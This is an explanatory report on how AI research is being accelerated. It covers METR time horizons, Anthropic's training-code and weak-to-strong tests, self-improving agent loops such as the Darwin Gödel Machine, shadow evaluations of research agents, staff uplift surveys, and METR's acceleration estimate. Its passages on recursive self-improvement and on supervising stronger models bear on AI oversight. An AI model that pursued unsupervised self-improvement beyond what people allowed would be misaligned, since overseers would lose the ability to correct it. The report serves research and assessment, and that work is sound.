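From 2019, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. By June 2026, Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. Its examples are Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024; Claude Sonnet 3.7, which managed 90-minute tasks a year later; and Claude Opus 4.6, which managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Over two years, a one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours if it doubles every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubles every four.

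*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January 2026 update, attributes the change to AI companies putting much more compute into reinforcement learning, which helps most with tasks that a program can grade, such as coding. A company that uses 1% of its training compute this way can easily raise the share tenfold, but it can repeat such an increase only a few times before it runs out of compute. The essay therefore predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That had not happened by November 2026, when the doubling time was still about 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information relayed by *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

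Some of the essay's readers also suspected noise in the newest 50% horizon estimates, and one of them said that some METR staff did too. If b in the formula stays the same from one model to the next, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. Early in 2026 their growth rates seemed to differ, with the 80% horizon back on its older, slower slope. METR itself considers the two trends very similar. The question matters for RSI because, in a loop without people, nobody can correct the half of attempts that fail at the 50% horizon.

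The scale may also have exaggerated part of the speed-up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between two minutes and half an hour, each doubling added almost no difficulty. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models in Anthropic's example crossed most of this easy range between March 2024 and March 2025, when progress seemed to be speeding up. Above half an hour the usual assumption holds fairly well, so this effect can't explain the growth since March 2025.

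The overall trend has held up under other checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons of individual models changed much more. For example, METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, so a task that most people fail looks as short as it was for the few who completed it. Counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the longest tasks look too short and could also change the doubling time.

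### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

In early 2026, the best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model had solved so much of the test that few tasks were left to show the limit of its ability. METR had few very long tasks, and it had only guessed how long a person would need for many of them.

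When models can complete nearly all of a test's tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. After METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. Timing five people on a 40-hour task means paying for 200 hours of skilled work to get one data point. Long tasks are also less likely to have an answer that a program can check.

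On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The new tests include more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year had been 24-hour tasks, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

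The models did much worse on the tasks that called for judgment. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. These tasks are hard to place on a time-horizon chart because a person has to judge the quality of each answer instead of simply marking it right or wrong.

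METR's tasks are tidier than real work, even for engineering. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own daily use.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic tests each model it releases on a small version of one AI research job. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

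Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Suppose the original program takes 52 minutes and Claude's version takes one. If an engineer had already cut the time to two minutes before the test began, the same final program would count as a twofold speed-up. A frontier developer's main training code is presumably more like the engineer's version, since training is expensive and companies have good reason to remove waste. Code that runs across thousands of chips also has problems that don't arise when training a small model.

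The figures don't mean that Claude is 13 times as good as the researcher either. A fourfold speed-up halves the running time twice, and a 52-fold speed-up halves it nearly six times. Their working times may also have differed, since the researcher spent at most one working day and Anthropic doesn't report how long Claude took.

The comparison between models is much more reliable, because the starting code and the checks stay the same. In less than a year, Claude went from a little below the skilled person's result to far above it. Agents have also improved at reproducing published research. On CORE-Bench, where they must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. So agents are now very good at research tasks that consist of improving a number a computer can measure or reproducing a published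 one.

### Systems that improve part of themselves

Since 2025, several groups have built systems that improve part of themselves, unlike an agent that only speeds up someone else's training code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that can edit their own code. In each round, it takes an agent from the archive, has it produce a modified version of itself, and tests the new version on programming problems from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The scores decide which versions stay in the archive. Later versions can branch off from different ancestors, so the search doesn't depend on a single line of descent. The edits change only the agent's harness, not the weights of the underlying language model. In a review of earlier work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also point out that people chose the benchmarks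 and that some parts of the search procedure never change.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in the same year, uses a similar search to improve other programs. A language model proposes changes to an algorithm, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each candidate, and the model bases further proposals on the better ones. Google DeepMind reported improvements on mathematical and computing problems. The language model doesn't learn from the search, so it doesn't get better at proposing changes.

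Systems from 2026 mostly apply the same method to AI training and to research tools. This table is based on the review by Kirgis and colleagues.

| System | What the loop changes | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The coding agent's own code | Both benchmarks and parts of the search |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Algorithms and other programs | The automatic evaluators |
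| Autoresearch (March 2026) | Training code for a small language model | The measure of training loss or efficiency |
| Prime Intellect's NanoGPT agents (May 2026) | Training settings for a small language model | The targets for speed and quality |
| AIDE² (July 2026) | The tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop | The benchmarks that decide which changes stay |

Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat the human baseline. AIDE² comes closest to recursive self-improvement (RSI), because an inner loop runs experiments while an outer loop rewrites the tools and instructions the inner loop uses. Weco, which built it, announced it as the first evidence of RSI. It may well qualify under broad definitions of the term, but it improves those tools and instructions and does not train a successor model.

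OpenAI described something closer to one model building another in July 2026, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention this, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work Sol did.

An agent's score can rise even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose a loop makes 100 edits that have no effect, and tests each version on 60 problems that the agent solves half the time. By luck alone, the best version will score about 66%. If the developers report that score, the agent will appear to have improved by 16 percentage points.

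*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) has a checklist for catching such errors. It covers whether the headline score comes from the same tasks used to select the changes, and whether the loop beats a plain search with the same budget, such as taking the best of many attempts by an unchanging agent. The strictest control replaces the feedback with noise, for example by accepting changes at random. If the score still rises, the feedback did not produce the gain. The checklist also records whether the loop changes the system that runs it or a separate target. The Darwin Gödel Machine counts as improving itself on this item, but AlphaEvolve, as described here, does not.

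In one small, informal test, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of failed research runs and asked it to improve the harness so that the failures would not recur. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems. The task lacked the quick, reliable score that every system in the table depends on.

### The weak-to-strong project

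In April 2026, Anthropic published what it called the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The project addressed a problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them, those people will sometimes give them wrong answers to learn from. Researchers study this by having a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one and measuring how much of its ability the stronger model retains.

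The measure is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4%.

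Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, and shared findings with one another, and Anthropic says they designed every experiment themselves. They worked for a total of 800 agent-hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents worked ten times as many hours.

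People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which is probably why Kirgis and colleagues list the project among tests with verifiable goals, although Anthropic calls it open-ended. The agents chose their own methods, which makes this harder than speeding up a program. But they could use the score to check whether they were getting closer, so it mattered less if many of their ideas were mediocre. A researcher who asks why a model has started to lie has no such score and must first decide what would count as an answer.

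The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because the agents found methods suited to the particular models and data in the experiment, as often happens when anyone works hard to raise a single score. This limitation matters for RSI because a developer needs findings that still hold in its next big training run.

### The next-step test

Anthropic tested judgment more directly with records of its own researchers at work. It collected 129 moments from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. The researchers were working on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic showed various Claude models each session only up to that moment and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's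 choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Winning these comparisons is easier than it sounds, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the person had chosen badly. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This helps to rule out a judge that simply prefers whatever Claude writes. (It could still favour the researcher in these cases, since it knew that the researcher's move had worked.)

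The two results give a rough estimate of how Claude would do if it made every decision. Suppose researchers go wrong at one moment in five, and that the 64% and 20% rates apply. Claude's choice would then be better at 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 20 ≈ 29% of all moments. It would be better half the time only if researchers went wrong at about two moments in three. The test therefore suggests that Claude could be useful for a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when that opinion is better than the original plan, but it doesn't support putting Claude in charge of the research.

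### Research questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues went further and gave agents whole research questions. They worked with researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Neither paper was public yet, so no agent could look up the answers. An agent received a paper's central question, tried to answer it and wrote its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

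One question, from a team including the UK AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other, with authors from the University of Toronto, was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the predictions worse, before anyone knew the right answers, and it had to exploit something special about this kind of model.

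In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for running experiments, and full web access. The agents did not come close to spending the $3,000.

The authors rejected both papers. The one on personality traits scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject"), and the one on the alarm scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). Twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a "Weak Accept" beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%.

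The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline, and ask for clearer writing, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle. Nine of eleven forecasters had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The literature reviews also impressed the authors, who found some minor results interesting.

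The early hypotheses were reasonable too, and resembled the authors' own first ideas. The problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, after small tests with artificial changes to the data. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of going back to look for a better approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the special features of these models were no help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

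The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

Both agents had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but the real problem was the design of the experiments. They also lost track of their instructions and exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified both papers.

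Neither agent seemed to understand how much it could still do in the time left. One declared the project finished seven hours before its deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on open problems in several sciences. In its early experiments, agents also often stopped before they had a complete answer, so its designers now restart an agent up to five times.

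To check whether the harness had caused the poor result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Unlike the Claude agent, which had spent too little, this agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a realistic dataset, which the Claude agent had mostly done without, but it made no new contribution either.

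The study is limited to two papers and five runs, including two pilots. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The researchers who led the study also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that RSI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. But these biases probably didn't decide the result, because the AI reviewers had no competing paper to defend and raised many of the same objections.

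The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI R&D, so the researchers could not test the company's strongest model. By November, METR was already measuring GPT-6 Astra. The study is good evidence about the agents available in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about current ones.

The rejections can be reconciled with earlier successes. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop, and a company called Intology reported that a main conference had accepted a paper its system, Zochi, had produced with some human help. Those papers went through ordinary blind review, where the outcome depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected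 if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and publicise only the acceptances.

### The dispute over research taste

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) uses the study to argue that recent progress doesn't point toward RSI. Much of the improvement in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Salvaggio accepts that these gains are real but argues that they don't show progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need. Without new input, such a system would repeat and amplify its own output until only noise was left, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

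The first part of this argument fits the evidence well, since the same generation of agents that handled all the engineering in the NeurIPS projects could not rescue a failing idea. The microphone comparison goes further than the study supports, because the agents' weights did not change and no agent trained on another's output. The agents' failure to start again also need not be permanent.

Anthropic replies that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Models once could not explain jokes, solve linguistic riddles or work out what other people believe, but later learned to. On this view, the rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test is an early sign that models are acquiring research taste in the same way.

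The precedents are encouraging, but feedback on research taste is harder to get. Anyone can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke makes sense, but a choice of research direction may take months to evaluate. Even then, nobody knows what the rejected direction would have produced. Reinforcement learning needs a great many graded attempts, so a company can't simply train for taste as it trains for coding.

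A reliable AI reviewer could get around this by grading research proposals in minutes. The reviewers in the NeurIPS study at least recognised bad work that the agents kept trying to defend, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a reviewer to train better researchers. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing AI reviewers on both strong and weak unpublished papers would help show whether they can tell them apart, and would cost much less than six-day research runs.

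Even if AI's research taste doesn't improve soon, that may not hold back AI development much if Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental. Kirgis and colleagues concede they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If a developer mostly needs better scores on goals it has already chosen, the 52-fold test and the weak-to-strong project are closer to its work than a NeurIPS paper is. The rejected papers are a better guide if the developer regularly has to recognise that a whole approach is failing and find another.

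## Staff surveys and controlled trials: how much faster people work

An AI agent that can't run a research project alone may still save its user a lot of time. *Uplift* is the amount of work a person gets done with AI divided by the amount they would get done without it in the same time, so a researcher who gets twice as much done has an uplift of 2. Researchers usually estimate uplift by surveying people or by running a trial that randomly assigns when people may use AI.

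### Anthropic's poll of its research staff

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers report comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across the company's research teams. Anthropic says employees were asked how much output they produced with the new Mythos Preview model compared with no AI models, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The median answer was about 4×.

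Counting only projects people would have worked on anyway is an improvement on an earlier staff survey. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked how Claude affected people's productivity and offered answers such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", without defining what counts as getting something done. Staff reported a 50% productivity boost, but Anthropic also found that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building interactive dashboards and other nice-to-have tools.

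Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4×, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

### Three meanings of uplift

Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on two experiments without AI. With AI, the same two experiments take 20 hours. The uplift on the work the researcher would have done anyway is 2.

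The researcher uses the other 20 hours to build a dashboard and clean up some old code, which would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the whole week's output would have taken 160 hours, so if everything counts, the uplift is 4.

But the team has results from two experiments, the same number it would have had without AI. If other people have booked all the chips, the researcher couldn't have run a third. Any speedup in research progress comes only from the dashboard and the tidier code, which may hardly help.

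A researcher could honestly report either 2× or 4× for this week, depending on how they interpret the question. METR (2026) tried to separate the two readings in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked one question about speed, meaning how much longer the work would have taken without AI, and others about value, such as how long it would have taken to deliver *equally valuable* work. If the dashboard and cleanup are together worth half an experiment, the researcher's value uplift is only 1.25×.

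The median answer was 3× for speed, but only 1.4× to 2× for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have tended to think of the tasks they do now, including those they took on only because AI made them quick. The wording of the March poll should have discouraged this, though it can't have stopped everyone.

METR also examined the seven people who claimed a value uplift of at least 10× on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work in only two cases, and was confident that both people were overstating the gain. In a third case, the agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as an increase in the amount of output than in its value.

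Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they remembered the results of METR's experiment testing such estimates.

### The 2025 trial

That experiment ran between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.

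A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and could also choose not to use any. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Because the list of tasks was fixed before the coin flip, producing longer code or splitting one job into several couldn't make AI look more useful.

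Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Beforehand, they had predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The measured times came from the developers' own records of how long they spent on each task. Their general impression of the tools was wrong even though the slowdown appeared in those records.

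The trial is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. The confidence interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2% to 39%, the tools were far weaker than today's, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The projects also had very high standards, and the developers knew the code extremely well, so they may have had less to gain than most people. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI would not help in other settings or in the future.

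The developers believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were working at about 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. This error is relevant to the March poll, but there is no good reason to expect the same error from different people using much stronger models. Dividing Anthropic's 4× by 1.5, which gives about 2.7×, would therefore not be a reliable correction.

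### The follow-up, and the developers who wouldn't give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
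| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The direction of the estimated effect has changed, but both of the newer intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were often missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too.

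Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, nearly doubling the developer's speed. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the trial will show no speedup.

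*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and found some support for this explanation. The speed-up was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers had the most reason to keep these tasks out of the experiment.

Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long the first one took. Some developers said the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed between the two conditions, so the trial didn't always compare the same work. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI.

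METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably. Finding people who will work without AI gets harder as it becomes more useful.

### The survey in Anthropic's February risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic used a much smaller survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. The company had few tests left that Claude Opus 4.6 could fail, so its risk report relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and harness.

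In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR considered the small sample a minor problem and the answer options a significant one. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance of automating an entry-level researcher's job at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely, even though a 40% chance is not reassuring. METR also doubted that people could judge the limits of a model they had not used for long, and cited its own trial as a reason for scepticism.

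The survey's framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees were told in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a threshold for stronger safeguards. A label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR treated this as a minor issue.

Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that following up only the more worrying answers can still bias a result.

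METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research.

Anthropic repeated the survey for Mythos Preview with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to with three months of work on the harness. Anthropic did not question them further this time, but said it suspected the numbers would fall if it did.

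Incentives could bias these surveys in the opposite direction from the March poll. Employees who like their company's product may overstate how much it helps them, while those who know that a high answer could trigger new restrictions may understate what it can do.

### What a true uplift of 4 would imply

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that the 4× figure was very unlikely to be right if taken literally. It proposed a strict test, under which an uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be just as productive if everyone there gave up AI but could work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing.

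Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess was about 1.55×. It thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in detail would give estimates closer to 1.5× than to 4×.

Even a true 4× would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs compute. Redwood Research uses this rough formula for the speed of AI R&D:

speed of AI R&D = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

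If labour quadruples and compute stays the same, AI R&D goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to this research and one third to bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast. On the same assumptions, multiplying labour by 1.55 makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

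The same poll result can look alarming or unimportant depending on the exponents used to convert uplift into overall progress. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Across that range, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Redwood expects progress to double at an uplift of about 5, whereas Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed.

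Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that others at METR dispute, estimated uplift from Anthropic's code instead. The simplest version of the calculation treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If that share was half, and only the amount of code has changed, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 after allowing for AI helping less with important code, and Kwa settled on about 2.5.

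This reasoning assumes that researchers produced the extra code because it was worth producing. If more code were useless without more thinking, sensible researchers would have switched to thinking long before they were writing eight times as much code. But people may also produce code because it has become easy or fun. Developers in METR's 2025 trial also wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they had AI, and correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2.

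The share of researchers' time spent coding makes an even larger difference. If it was only a quarter before AI, the simple formula gives about 1.7, close to Redwood Research's guess. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how its researchers spent their time in 2024 and how they spend it now.

### Measuring uplift inside a frontier developer

A poll is the easiest of these methods to use inside a company. It can cover the whole job, including planning and discussion, which leave few records. If the same people answered the same questions every few months, it could also show whether uplift was rising. METR recommends asking about value, and suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people who do the work. But respondents still have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI, and the 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge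 this. A median answer of 4× is good evidence that staff find AI very helpful, but not that the true uplift is 4× rather than 2×.

Work records avoid relying on respondents' memory, because the finished work can be used to estimate how long it would have taken by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5× to 13× for seven technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long code by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work on 8% of the days they contributed, up from 2% a year earlier, so the tools had clearly changed what they could produce in a day. Both results are upper limits on uplift, because people without AI would have built less or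 built something different.

Only a trial includes observations of people working without AI, so only a trial can show that AI caused a gain and measure it for the tasks included. Running a trial at Anthropic or OpenAI would require researchers to give up agents for a random part of their work while competing with other companies, and the heaviest users would probably object most. Assigning fixed tasks would stop people from withholding tasks they dread doing by hand from the trial, but would not show how they use the time they save. Assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI would also prevent this withholding, but even more people might refuse, and the company would need more participants to detect an effect.

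Any such trial would still measure uplift rather than the speed of research. To calculate the second from the first, the company would have to know how much its progress depends on labour and how much on compute, which is the part of Redwood Research's formula that is based on guesses.

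## METR's outside assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models are improving is a more direct way to find out whether AI research has sped up. The *acceleration factor* is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, the factor is 2. Calculating it doesn't require guessing how long a job would have taken without AI. But the factor doesn't show why progress sped up, and it depends heavily on the scale used.

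In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR tried to estimate this factor for Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. (Claude Code arrived partway through the earlier period, so AI was already giving some help by then. The true factor could be a little higher than this comparison suggests.)

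### What METR had access to

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw measurements from both stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

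Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for those models.

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, but METR does not accept compensation for it, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

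The risk of losing access to companies probably puts more pressure on METR than money does. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in its review of the February risk report and again in November.

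### How the capabilities index works

Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and scores stop rising. This makes an ordinary benchmark a poor measure of progress over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that newer benchmarks can keep measuring progress after older ones saturate.

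The index uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A program fits *C*, *D* and *a* to all the known scores at once. This resembles METR's time-horizon curve, but the difficulty comes from how well models do rather than how long people take on the tasks.

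Suppose model A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, while model B has taken only the new one and scored 50%. The program ranks B above A and can estimate that B would also do very well on the old benchmark. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored about 154. The units are arbitrary, but the growth in scores over time gives a rate of progress.

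Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and Anthropic combines them with Epoch AI's public data. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the overlap between the internal and public scores is sparse, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

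Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. This calculation requires a date for each model, but a model that Anthropic never released has no launch date. METR's data include the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees. That date is also more relevant to RSI, because a model can start helping to build its successor long before its public release.

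### An estimate of 1.9, and how far it moves

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the later rate as about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
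| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, from all its evidence | About 2; a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

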